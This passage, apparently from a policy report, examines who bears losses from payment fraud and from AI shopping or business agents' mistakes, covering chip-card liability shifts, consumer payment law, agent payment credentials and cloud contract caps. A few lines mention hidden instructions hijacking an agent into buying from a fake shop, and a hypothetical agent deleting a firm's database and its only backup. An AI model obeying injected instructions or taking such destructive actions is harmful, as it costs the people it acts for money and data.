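Gas stations provide a rough comparison group, because the networks delayed their liability shift until October 2020. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) uses data from payment processors for the year after the rule took effect for other merchants. Chip payments made up 46% of in-person sales by value at grocery stores and 32% at department stores, but only 1% at gas stations. The delay may not explain the whole gap, because card readers built into fuel pumps are harder to replace than countertop terminals.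 Among the merchants that did face the rule, those with the highest losses on stripe payments switched to chips fastest. Department and grocery stores had the highest losses and the most chip payments, while restaurants had the lowest of both.

The rule also shifted a lot of fraud losses to merchants before it changed many terminals. Merchants' losses from in-person fraud on Visa and Mastercard payments rose from $1.02 to $6.88 per $10,000 of sales. They lost only 2 cents per $10,000 on payments where a terminal read a chip, but the issuer generally pays for fraud on those payments, so this figure doesn't show that chips stopped nearly all fraud. The processors in the study handled only 20% to 30% of such payments, and they were not all the same companies before and after.

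Some merchants had bought chip terminals but still had to pay for counterfeit fraud, because the terminals needed certification before they could accept chips and there was a queue. Processors may have served large merchants first, leaving some small and medium-sized shops liable while they waited. Visa eased the rule in 2016. It stopped issuers from charging back counterfeit fraud below $25, and later that year limited them to ten counterfeit fraud chargebacks per account.

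### Where the fraud went

*Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) estimated that in-person card fraud fell at first, from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Counterfeit fraud, which is included in those figures, fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion (Federal Reserve, 2018). But fraud in remote payments, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion over the same year. Total card fraud therefore rose by about $400 million, although it stayed almost level as a share of spending.

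The chip rule may have pushed some fraud online, but remote fraud was already growing. The increase did not come only from people shopping online more, because the rate of remote fraud also rose, from $15.45 to $18.71 per $10,000. In Britain, remote fraud climbed after a liability shift in 2005 and peaked in 2008, according to Dark Reading's *EMV*. But *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found no such surge on American debit cards. On the networks that include Visa and Mastercard, the remote fraud rate rose by $2.60 per $10,000 in the two years before the chip rule and by less than $2 in the two years after it.

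One of Hayashi's explanations is that stealing in American shops was still easy after the chip rule, so thieves had little reason to leave. On Visa and Mastercard-type debit networks, counterfeit fraud fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, but was back to $9.10 by 2021. In France and Australia it was about 10 cents. Hayashi's February 2026 update for the Kansas City Fed puts the American figure at $8.00 in 2023. These are estimates for larger banks' debit cards, and they rest on an assumption about how those banks' customers split their spending between shops and remote purchases, but the gap with France and Australia is too large for the method to explain.

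Part of the explanation is that American cards kept their magnetic stripes. A thief can copy the stripe, put it on a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and let the terminal fall back to reading the stripe. The issuer generally bears the loss on such payments, but refusing them all would also turn away honest customers whose chips had failed.

The American rule also required less than the European ones. Many countries combined the chip with a PIN, which makes a stolen card much harder to use. American credit cards came with a chip and a signature, and from 2018 the networks dropped the signature. Mastercard, American Express and Discover shifted liability for lost and stolen cards towards the less secure side, but Visa did not. On Visa and Mastercard-type debit networks, fraud with lost or stolen cards tripled between 2015 and 2023, from $1.60 to $4.80 per $10,000. The liability shift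 got merchants to install chip terminals because it penalised those without them, but it did much less to get anyone to ask for a PIN.

The longer record of who bears the losses is also discouraging. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* gives total debit card fraud at larger banks and the share each party absorbed. Multiplying the total by each share gives the following losses per $10,000 of spending, in shops and online combined.

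| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | $4.70 | $5.00 |
| Merchants | $3.00 | $8.80 |
| Cardholders | $0.10 | $3.80 |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.60 |

Fraud more than doubled, yet the issuers' losses barely changed, partly because of the chip rule and partly because merchants generally pay for online fraud and online shopping grew enormously over those twelve years. The rise in cardholders' losses is harder to explain, because neither the law nor the networks' consumer protection rules changed between 2011 and 2021. Hayashi suggests that banks may have made refunds harder to get, or that customers may have become slower to report fraud, but the cause is unknown. If the first explanation is right, banks did on a smaller scale what British banks had done with cash machines.

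### Checking who is buying online

3-D Secure is a protocol that lets a card issuer check who is making an online purchase, for example by asking for a one-time code or a fingerprint. If a payment passes the check and later turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer bears the loss instead of the merchant, so a merchant can shed much of its fraud liability by using the protocol. Yet Hayashi reports that American merchants and banks have adopted it only narrowly, while it is common in Britain, Australia and the European Union.

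The extra step can cost merchants sales because some shoppers give up. In 2021, American merchants lost $13.40 to fraud for every $10,000 of remote debit spending on Visa and Mastercard-type networks. A merchant that keeps 20% of each sale as profit would lose the same amount if the extra step drove away $67 of every $10,000 in sales. Even if 3-D Secure removed all its fraud losses, the merchant would therefore be better off without the check if more than about one shopper in 150 gave up. American merchants also had other tools against online fraud, some of which shoppers never notice.

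Competition makes this worse, because a shopper who dislikes one site's checkout can switch to another in seconds. If every merchant has to add the same step, none of them loses customers to a rival with an easier checkout. The European Union has had roughly this kind of rule since 2020, when its law began requiring strong customer authentication, which is multi-factor authentication for payments. The law exempts some payments, including certain small or low-risk ones.

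The latest joint report from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that card payments with strong authentication generally suffered less fraud than those without it. According to the EBA (2025), card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require strong authentication and merchants often skip it. Payments abroad are probably riskier for other reasons too, so authentication probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the comparison with the United States also suggests that authentication reduces fraud. In 2023, remote card fraud in the area was $10.30 per $10,000, compared with more than $19.20 on both types of American debit network.

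These figures exclude legitimate purchases that people abandoned at the extra step, so the rule could have cut fraud sharply and still cost merchants more in lost sales than it saved them. The exemptions reduce that cost, but the EBA says that new types of fraud often target exempt payments.

Thieves also get around the check by persuading customers to pass it for them. Total payment fraud in the area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, although it stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on bank transfers, mainly because scammers had tricked them into making the payment. On card payments, customers in several countries bore more than half of the losses, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025).

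### Payments that the victim approved

Britain went further than the EU. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms there have had to reimburse most people whom scammers trick into sending a bank transfer, up to a limit. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. British banks, which once refused to believe customers who said they had not made a withdrawal, now have to compensate many customers who admit they made the payment.

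Charging the receiving firm matters because scammers need accounts to receive the money, and they often recruit other people, called money mules, to provide them. The University of Cambridge's *The Bank Fraud Resource Page* describes research that found banks quickly removed fake websites that used their own name but ignored websites that recruited mules, because it was hard to tell which bank would suffer. A bank that has to cover half of every scam payment its accounts receive has a much clearer reason to look for mules among its customers.

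International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) argues that banks often have to compensate victims even when the fraud began outside their systems, and that other companies should share the responsibility. This is partly right. A bank can't take down a fake advertisement on a social network, and the network has less reason to do so if the bank pays. But banks can prevent some of the losses themselves. The sending bank can delay an unusual transfer, and the receiving bank can freeze an account that is emptied within minutes of every deposit.

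A useful test of whether such a rule prevents scams is whether they fall faster on the payments it covers than on those it doesn't, and whether criminals move to the uncovered payments. The share of stolen money that victims get back is a poor measure of prevention because it could rise to 100% while criminals stole as much as before.

### Conditions for a liability shift to work

These cases suggest four conditions for moving liability to work. The party that pays must be able to prevent the loss, and it must know which measure will free it from liability. Others must be able to check whether it took that measure, and somebody must be able to make it pay.

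| Rule | Who could act | Measure that avoids liability | How others can check | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cash machines | The bank | None, apart from proving customer fraud | Evidence in each dispute | Courts and the Federal Reserve |
| US chip cards | The merchant and the issuer | Chip terminal or chip card | Payment record | Card networks, through chargebacks |
| 3-D Secure | The merchant | An authenticated payment | Payment record | Card networks, through chargebacks |
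| British scam refunds | Sending and receiving firms | None for most scams | Refund records | The regulator |

The chip rule met all four conditions for most merchants, and chip terminals spread quickly. For merchants where it didn't meet the first condition, such as small shops waiting for certification, the rule only moved the cost of fraud onto them. 3-D Secure also meets all four conditions, but American merchants still had a reason to avoid it, because the reward for using a control must also exceed the sales lost to the friction it adds.

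Unlike the American chip rule, the American cash-machine rule named no security measure. This was reasonable, since the bank ran almost the whole system and could choose whichever precaution gave the best value. Naming a measure is more useful when two parties each have to upgrade, as with chip cards and terminals, because otherwise each can blame the other. But a named measure can go out of date or leave out something important, as the American chip rule left out the PIN.

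A liability shift for agents would be easiest to apply to testable controls, such as a spending limit or an undo window. If the shift required a filter for hijacked agents, a vendor might buy the cheapest one that satisfied the rule, much as British banks bought equipment that looked good in a dispute.

A party that has to bear a loss can also avoid it by refusing the business. In 2023 the average remote debit purchase in the United States was $63.96, and issuers received an average fee of 22 cents on debit payments that were subject to the federal fee cap and went through networks like Visa and Mastercard. If the issuer bears the whole loss, as it generally does after a 3-D Secure check, it loses money on average by approving any payment with more than about a 1 in 290 chance of being fraudulent. Yet 289 of every 290 payments at that level of risk would be honest. In practice, an issuer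 would refuse fewer payments than this calculation suggests, because customers whose cards keep failing will switch to another one. A vendor that had to cover agents' mistakes would face a similar choice, and if it earned only a few cents from each agent's payment, it might find it cheaper to keep agents out than to build better controls.

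## Who pays when an agent makes a bad purchase

Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to replace a water filter that normally costs $40, and the agent orders the wrong model for $80. The shop described the filter accurately and shipped what the agent ordered, and no thief was involved. The law firm FBT Gibbons uses a similar purchase to illustrate a gap in American consumer protection.

If the shop takes returns, a customer whose agent makes a bad purchase might lose only the postage. If the sale was final, who bears the loss under US rules depends mostly on how the agent paid. An infrastructure vendor that never pays for such mistakes has less reason to prevent them.

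### Paying from a bank account

Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts, including debit card purchases. BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a copy of the regulation, defines a transfer as unauthorised if somebody else initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave an access device (a card, a PIN or another means of starting a payment). The exclusion ends only when the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

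The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency behind the regulation, holds consumers "fully liable" for what family members or co-workers spend when they exceed the authority the consumer gave them (*Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*). If a customer lends a debit card to a brother who buys the wrong filter for $80, the bank owes the customer nothing. The same is probably true if the customer gives the card to an AI agent, even if the agent spends $800.

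It is unclear whether software counts as a "person" under this rule. If it doesn't, the obvious alternative is to treat the agent as a tool the customer used to pay, which also makes the payment the customer's own.

Regulation E gives customers no way to authorise an agent only up to a limit. They can tell the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments altogether, but telling the agent to spend at most $50 doesn't change what the bank owes them if the agent spends $80. A credential scoped to $50 can enforce the limit, because the payment system refuses the $80 charge before it can lead to a dispute.

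A transfer is unauthorised, however, if the person who initiated it got the access device through fraud or robbery. If a fake shop tricks the agent into revealing a card number and a thief then uses it, the customer has a good case for a refund. The case is weaker if a hidden instruction makes the agent itself buy from the fake shop, because the customer gave the agent the card.

Under terms that took effect on 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, who is responsible for managing the tool's access (Wells Fargo, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). The bank can also block such tools. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes blunter wording from the full agreement, under which an agent's transactions count as authorised by the customer "without further verification".

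These terms change little for a consumer whose agent buys the wrong filter, because Regulation E already leaves that loss with the customer. They might matter more after an attack, although the law behind Regulation E doesn't let consumers waive its protections. Businesses are more exposed because Regulation E doesn't cover them and, as Faisal reports, the new terms also apply to business banking.

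Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs business payment orders. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's guide, explains that a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment, even if it was unauthorised. The small firm with the invoice agent therefore has less protection against a fraudulent transfer than a household.

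Goodwin considers the division of losses between banks and customers largely settled, but at least one large bank seems less sure. Bank of America said in October 2026 that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it developed protocols to establish who is liable for payments that AI authorises (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Terms like Wells Fargo's are another response to the same uncertainty. They let a bank admit agents without paying for their mistakes, so they also give it little reason to build narrower permissions.

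Some bank payments leave the customer with even fewer options. Under the May 2026 edition of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, a customer can't cancel an instant bill payment after sending it. The recipient doesn't have to return the money, even if the customer entered the wrong amount or the goods weren't as expected. The bank only has to pass on the customer's refund request. A debit card payment gives the customer a chance of a chargeback.

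### Paying by credit card

Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* excludes from unauthorised use any purchase by someone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and apparent authority can exist merely because the cardholder's conduct made it look as if the person had permission. The same page repeats the principle about family members and co-workers. Buying the wrong filter with a credit card is therefore probably authorised too, so the $50 limit wouldn't apply.

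For real theft, the limit protects businesses as well as consumers. A company whose employees have ten or more cards from one issuer can agree to different terms, but a three-person firm keeps the protection. That firm is therefore safer if its invoice agent pays by credit card than by bank transfer.

Credit card holders can also dispute billing errors, which the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* defines to include charges for goods that the customer did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. The CFPB gives the example of a customer who refuses delivery because the goods don't comply with the contract. But the agent agreed to buy this model of filter, and the shop delivered it. The customer would have a much better case if the shop's listing had wrongly said that the filter fitted their machine.

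Cardholders can also raise against the issuer most claims they have against the shop. They must first try to resolve the dispute with the shop, the purchase must have cost more than $50, and it must have taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law determines where an online purchase took place. The $80 filter meets the price requirement, but the customer still needs a claim against the shop, and may not have one if the shop did what it agreed to do.

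On paper, the customer loses with either kind of card, but Goodwin expects a different result in practice for credit cards. A customer who just dislikes what the agent chose has a reason to describe the problem as one of acceptance or delivery. If the issuer accepts the claim, it refunds the customer and can usually recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, so it has little reason to defend the shop.

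### What a shop can prove

Card networks sort disputes over an agent's mistakes under their ordinary codes, according to Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments*, and the customer's complaint determines which evidence the shop needs. The dispute is about permission if the customer denies authorising the order, and about the product page if they say the item was not as described. Neither code quite fits a customer who asked the agent for a filter, but not the one it bought.

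A shop can answer some fraud claims by pointing to earlier purchases that the customer didn't dispute. Visa made this easier on 24 October 2026, and Chargeflow reports that purchases from more than one merchant now count. This helps shops that an agent is using for the first time. But a history of undisputed purchases is only evidence that the real customer was behind the order, not that they wanted the product the agent chose.

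Chargeflow sells help with chargebacks, so it has an interest in making them sound difficult, but shops do lose money on them. If a shop buys the filter for $64, sells it for $80, and then loses both the payment and the filter, it needs four more sales to recover the $64. Goodwin adds that payment companies may penalise or drop merchants with high chargeback rates. Visa's monitoring rules have no separate allowance for agent orders, so a shop that accepts orders from careless agents could risk losing its ability to take any card payments.

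Shopify, whose software runs online stores, has responded by giving merchants more evidence for disputes over agent orders. PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) reports that the company began doing this on 25 November. Shopify already collects evidence automatically and submits it for the merchant.

This is an audit log with an obvious commercial purpose. Shopify's customers are the merchants, and a merchant who wins disputes has less reason to turn agents away. But the evidence doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong filter. It mostly helps shift the loss back to the shopper, much as the British banks' security equipment shifted losses to their customers. Better records could still help prevent bad purchases indirectly if they show merchants which agents cause the most disputes.

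### A claim against the agent provider

The agent provider is probably best placed to prevent the mistake. It knows what the customer typed, what the agent searched for and why it picked this filter, while the bank sees little more than an amount and a merchant. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. That would be consistent with Varian's rule, which assigns a loss to whoever can avoid it most cheaply.

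US payment law doesn't settle who pays when a user and an agent provider dispute a purchase. Goodwin explains that general contract and agency principles decide these disputes case by case. The result depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. If the user set a limit of $50 and the agent spent $80, the user has a strong argument against the provider. If the user only said "get me a new filter", the provider can reply that the agent did as it was asked.

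No customer can anticipate every way an instruction might go wrong. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight matching all the traveller's stated preferences but leaving only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition. Asking the user to review all the terms before each purchase would prevent more of these disputes but make the agent less attractive.

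Even a customer with a good case would rarely sue over $40, so a provider could make thousands of small mistakes without facing many claims. Large merchants can negotiate contracts that make the agent provider cover their losses, but Goodwin notes that small merchants are less likely to have the bargaining power to do this.

An agent provider that runs its own payment service might take on more duties under Regulation E. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, the regulation treats a company as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers. A provider's own wallet might meet this test, depending on how it works. The possible extra duties give providers a reason to leave the payment service to a bank or processor, even if running it themselves would let them build better controls.

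The CFPB has also been reconsidering who may access financial data as a consumer's representative, and whether that representative must put the consumer's interests first. But FBT Gibbons points out that this would not settle what happens when an agent follows its settings and still buys something the customer didn't want.

| How the agent paid | Main protection | Who probably bears the loss on the filter |
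|---|---|---|
| Consumer debit card | Regulation E and chargebacks | Customer, unless a chargeback succeeds |
| Consumer instant transfer | Regulation E | Customer |
| Consumer credit card | Regulation Z and chargebacks | Customer on paper, often the shop in practice |
| Business bank transfer | Article 4A and the bank's terms | The business |

### Credentials made for agents

Older payment checks work poorly for agents. 3-D Secure, the online check described earlier, uses signals such as the customer's device, location and typing. An agent in a data centre looks suspicious, so the issuer may ask for a one-time code that the agent can't receive. FBT Gibbons reports that the payment then times out.

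Card rules also divide payments into those the customer makes and those a merchant makes later with stored card details. An agent's purchase may fit neither category. A customer who told an agent last week to wait for a lower price isn't present when it buys, and if the agent picks a shop the customer has never used, no earlier transaction gives that shop permission to charge the card. Payment companies have therefore designed new credentials for agents.

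**Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol** helps a shop distinguish an approved agent from a malicious bot. Visa launched it in October 2025 and developed it with Cloudflare. FBT Gibbons describes three parts:

1. A signature proves that the agent has the network's approval.
2. An identity record links the agent to an existing customer.
3. A second signature covers a code computed from the payment details, so the shop can detect any change to them.

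According to FBT Gibbons, the system refuses any payment over the customer's limits before the card is authorised, and leaves a record that the shop can use as evidence. A $50 limit would stop the purchase of the $80 filter, but under a $100 limit the purchase would pass every check, because the agent is genuine, the customer is real and nobody altered the payment.

**Mastercard's agentic tokens** extend the substitute card numbers already used for phone payments. They are part of Agent Pay, which Mastercard has offered since April 2025, according to Chargeflow. The shop can charge a token without seeing the card number, and the token links the payment to an agent. As with Visa's protocol, the token is good evidence of which agent paid but shows little about why that agent chose this filter.

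Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closest to recording what the customer wanted. It uses signed statements called mandates. An intent mandate sets out the customer's conditions, and a cart mandate fixes the items and the price. The signatures also make it harder for a hidden instruction to change the order on its way to the shop.

If the customer is present, they can check the cart before they sign. If the agent buys later, the intent mandate is the only mandate that records the customer's own conditions. A mandate for a named model at no more than $50 would rule out this purchase on both model and price. A mandate for "a replacement filter" would permit it, and the customer's signature would then help the shop in a dispute. To be fully protected, the customer has to look up the model number, which is part of the work they wanted the agent to do.

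**The shared payment token** in Stripe and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol has Stripe's spending cap, described earlier. Each token also works at only one shop and for one cart total, according to FBT Gibbons. A hijacked agent therefore can't use a token issued for the filter to buy a laptop elsewhere. But if the cart contains the wrong filter at $80, a token for $80 will pay for it.

| Credential | What it ties together | When it would stop the $80 filter |
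|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Agent, customer and payment details | The customer's limit is below $80 |
| Mastercard agentic token | Agent and card | The customer's limit is below $80 |
| AP2 mandates | Customer's conditions, items and price | The mandate names the model or a lower price |
| Shared payment token | Shop and cart total | The customer rejects the cart |

All four can do more to prevent theft than to prevent a poor choice, and they need support from shops or payment processors. A single-use virtual card, which Stripe also offers, works at almost any ordinary checkout and can have a tight spending limit. But the shop receives only a card number, without the evidence that the newer credentials provide. The shop may also pay more, since fees are usually higher on business cards than on consumer debit cards.

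The evidence available in a dispute can change quickly when OpenAI changes how customers check out. According to Chargeflow, the company moved ChatGPT purchases towards merchants' own checkouts in March 2026, then launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on 13 November. A shop using its own checkout controls only its own logs, which won't include the conversation in which the customer asked for the filter. The wallet's approval step for Dots purchases gives customers a chance to notice the price, but it also weakens their case if they don't notice that the model number is wrong.

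### What the card networks require

Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. FBT Gibbons reports that Visa's core rules now require identity checks that follow Visa's specifications, and the use of a token that Visa has approved for the purpose. Goodwin lists further duties for the companies that let users pay through agents. They must:

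- register with Visa
- verify and authenticate the user's instruction
- enforce limits that match what the user delegated
- keep records, including details of each transaction

These are real agent safety controls, and a provider can't drop them to win customers who prefer less friction, at least on Visa's network. They also meet most of the conditions that helped the chip-card rule work. The rules name specific measures, others can check them against the records, and Visa can impose penalties.

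But a shop that ignored the chip rule had to pay for counterfeit fraud, while a provider that breaks the agent rules mainly risks a network fine. If a provider follows the rules and its agent still buys the wrong filter, those rules don't require the provider to refund the customer. Goodwin says compliance probably protects a company from network penalties but not from claims that its agent broke a contract or exceeded its authority.

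By contrast, FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents as of April 2026, although the company had built agent features into its products. A bank handling a disputed agent purchase therefore had to apply Mastercard's rules on stored cards, authentication and ordinary disputes. This makes it harder for a provider to know which precautions will protect it, and so harder to justify paying for them.

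American Express has gone further by promising to cover errors by registered agents. This is much closer to a liability shift, because American Express loses money when one of those agents makes a mistake. It therefore has a reason to be selective about which agents it registers.

American Express can afford this perhaps because it issues many of its own cards as well as running the network, so it collects more of the fee on each purchase. In a hypothetical example, American Express earns $1.60 on an $80 purchase, a company that only runs a network earns 10 cents, and a typical mistake costs $40 to put right. American Express could then cover one mistake in every 25 purchases before using up its fees, while the other company could cover only one in every 400.

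Such a promise could lead customers to report an error whenever they regret a purchase, or to give their agents vaguer instructions because someone else pays for the results. A record like AP2's intent mandate would help the vendor as well as the customer by showing whether the agent had broken a stated condition.

### Which controls earn the networks money

Visa and Mastercard earn fees on payments, so they lose money whenever a shop blocks an agent or a bank declines the agent's card. When Visa announced its protocol, it cited a 4,700% increase in AI-driven traffic to US retail sites. A signature that lets shops admit legitimate agents can therefore increase sales, whereas most of the controls discussed earlier add friction.

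Visa is also competing to remain the way people pay. S&P Global (2026) describes one of Visa's new products as part of an effort to become basic infrastructure for purchases by agents. EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance* makes a similar point in its title. Visa runs a programme in which banks test agent payments with live cards and real merchants. This testing should lead the banks to decline fewer legitimate purchases.

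This gives the networks a strong commercial reason to limit how each credential can be used. A stolen token that works at only one shop for one amount is worth little to a thief, and banks will approve more payments if they trust the limits. The networks have a weaker reason to check whether the filter fits, because they earn a fee even if it doesn't, and a fee based on the price is higher when the filter is more expensive.

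Visa still has some incentive to prevent these mistakes, because people who keep getting the wrong products will stop shopping through agents. But they might blame the agent provider instead of Visa, and switch to another agent that pays with the same card. Shops and agent providers have more incentive, because customers can leave them more easily. A shop could, for example, ask an agent for the machine's model number before selling a filter that can't be returned.

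Regulators could strengthen the incentive by requiring vendors to give refunds when an agent exceeds a spending limit, rather than for every regretted purchase. The vendor would refund the amount above the limit that the customer set and the vendor recorded. This rule would be easy to check and would encourage clear limits. It would do little for customers who set no limit, and vendors might respond by encouraging vague instructions, so it would work best alongside a sensible default limit.

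### Stablecoin payments without chargebacks

An agent can pay without a card by using x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The protocol uses stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar.

As FBT Gibbons describes it, the agent requests something from a website, the site replies with a demand for payment, and the agent sends a signed stablecoin payment. The payment settles instantly without needing anyone's approval. No customer, bank or shop has a right to reverse it. If the agent buys the wrong filter this way, the customer has to rely on the shop's goodwill or a legal claim.

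Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but they mostly do so at the request of courts or law enforcement. FBT Gibbons adds that federal stablecoin legislation covers reserves and redemption and doesn't give consumers a dispute process like the one in Regulation E.

This matters little for very small payments. If an agent pays one cent to read a web page, a dispute would cost far more than the page. The customer can also limit losses, without depending on a bank, by keeping only $20 in the agent's wallet. A wallet that holds $5,000 for ordinary shopping is much riskier, because one successful attack could empty it and the customer would have no way to get the money back.

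Merchants have good reason to prefer payments that customers can't reverse, especially if disputes over agents' purchases become common. Card networks can compete for customers by offering a way to recover their money, so they have a commercial reason to keep some protection. But if an agent picks the payment method, the customer might not learn that they have given up the right to a chargeback until the wrong item arrives. A developer could add refunds to a stablecoin system, for example by holding the money until the goods arrive, but somebody would then have to decide who can claim a refund and what proof they need.

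## Contracts, product law and insurance for cloud and business software

A firm whose agent deletes its sales records has no procedure like the chargeback a shopper can try when an agent buys the wrong product. The firm has a contract, which the vendor wrote, and in some places a law that overrides parts of that contract. If neither helps, it may have insurance.

### What the standard terms promise

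Cloud vendors share security duties with their customers. The vendor protects the buildings, the machines and the underlying software. The customer decides who can access its account and what they can do there, so it is responsible for an agent's permissions.

The AWS customer agreement (2026) follows this division. AWS promises reasonable measures to help customers secure their data, but leaves configuration and backups to them. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. If an agent uses a valid token to delete a database, the contract treats the deletion as the customer's own act.

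A separate policy from AWS (2025) makes customers and their users responsible for actions, and failures to act, resulting from their use of its AI services. The service terms from AWS (2026) also make the customer "solely responsible" for any transactions and disputes involving AgentCore Payments, which passes messages between an agent, a digital wallet and a seller. AWS wrote this term when the feature was in preview. In September it removed the word "preview" and changed nothing else of substance, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

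Business software vendors add an exclusion for other companies' products. In its *Main Services Agreement* (2026), Salesforce promises safeguards for the sales and customer records that businesses keep in its system. But it takes no responsibility if an outside app discloses, changes or deletes those records, and it doesn't vouch for outside apps, even those it has labelled "certified". If somebody sues Salesforce over an app the customer supplied, the customer must pay for Salesforce's defence, unless Salesforce broke the agreement.

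Google Cloud also makes customers responsible for their data, except where the agreement or the law provides otherwise. According to Google Cloud's summary of changes, its general terms have also covered Google Workspace, the business version of Gmail and Google's office software, since October 2025. So the same general contract now covers the mailbox that the invoice agent reads and a rented Google server.

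Even when the vendor is at fault, the terms limit what it pays.

| | AWS | Google Cloud and Workspace | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual limit on damages | 12 months' fees for the service involved | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the service involved |
| Customer's lost profits | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Limit for previews or free trials | Previews: 12 months' fees for the preview | Previews: $25,000, or the usual limit if lower | Free trials: nothing, or $1,000 where the law forbids that |

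The limits for previews matter because vendors often release agent controls as previews first. The AWS feature that checks an agent's tool requests spent about three months in preview, and Microsoft's risk score was still in preview in November. Early customers therefore try a new control when the vendor owes them least if it fails. Free trials can give customers even less protection. Certinia (2026), which sells business software, disclaims all liability for them as far as the law allows. AWS and Google do warn customers to keep sensitive or personal data out of previews.

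There is a reasonable case for capping damages. A vendor that charges $400 a month for a database can't know whether it holds data for a hobby project or for a whole company. The customer knows, and can keep a backup. If vendors had to cover every loss, they would raise prices for everybody, including customers with little to lose. But a cap based on fees doesn't depend on how much it would have cost the vendor to prevent the loss.

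### A refund against a $200,000 loss

Suppose a firm pays AWS $400 a month for a database, and the firm's AI agent deletes the database along with the only backup. The firm loses $120,000 in sales, owes its customers $50,000 in refunds, and spends $30,000 rebuilding its records. These figures are invented and add up to $200,000, the same as the incident in the earlier example.

| What went wrong | Most that AWS would owe | Least that the firm would bear |
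|---|---|---|
| The agent used a valid token | $0 | $200,000 |
| AWS broke its own security duty | $4,800 | $195,200 |

In the second case, the contract prevents the firm from recovering its lost sales and probably the refunds. The firm could try to recover its rebuilding costs, but AWS also excludes the value of the customer's content and caps its liability at $4,800, or 2.4% of the loss. In the earlier example, a vendor had to bear 2.5% of losses to justify even a control without friction. A vendor that paid the full cap after every incident would bear slightly less than that. But it would usually pay nothing, because most agent accidents involve a valid token.

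The cap can be much smaller if the service that failed is the safety control. At the prices quoted earlier, the invoice agent's 2,000 calls a month cost the firm 72 cents a year, including the policy checks. If a faulty check let a forbidden payment through, AWS could argue that it owes at most 72 cents, though a court might also count the fees for other services. Still, the usage pricing that makes controls cheap for small customers also leaves the vendor liable for very little if a control fails.

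If the database held people's personal data and those people sued AWS, the firm would even have to cover AWS's costs, as far as the law allows. The cap doesn't apply to that obligation.

Salesforce's fees are often higher, so its liability caps can be higher too. A firm that pays $40,000 a year could in theory recover 20% of a $200,000 loss. But if Salesforce breaks its promise not to weaken the security of its service, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract and get back the fees for the unused months. After nine months of a prepaid year, the refund would be $10,000. If the data left through an outside agent, Salesforce disclaims all responsibility.

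Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, which gives the vendor a reason to protect them better.

### The risk that vendors did agree to cover

Vendors do accept open-ended liability for one AI risk, copyright infringement. Under its service terms, AWS will defend customers against claims that the output of certain AI services infringes someone's intellectual property, and will pay any judgment, with no cap on damages. Salesforce also indemnifies customers against intellectual property claims, but offers no similar indemnity for deleted or leaked data.

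Microsoft, Google and others made similar promises in 2023, when business customers were worried about copyright lawsuits. The promises removed a reason not to buy. This is good evidence that vendors will take on a risk voluntarily if enough valuable customers hesitate to buy because of it.

AWS also doesn't have to pay under its indemnity if the customer failed to turn on the available filters. The indemnity therefore gives customers a reason to use the filters and gives AWS a reason to make them work. A vendor could cover agents' actions in the same way. It might promise to pay if an agent with a read-only token deletes a file, or if a deleted database can't be restored within the undo window, as long as the customer had turned those controls on.

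Catalini and colleagues expect companies to earn money from guarantees like this, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Agents' actions are harder to guarantee against than copyright claims because the damage depends on what the customer keeps in its account. A vendor would probably have to limit each payment, but even a $50,000 limit would be ten times what the firm in the example could recover.

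### The theft through Drift

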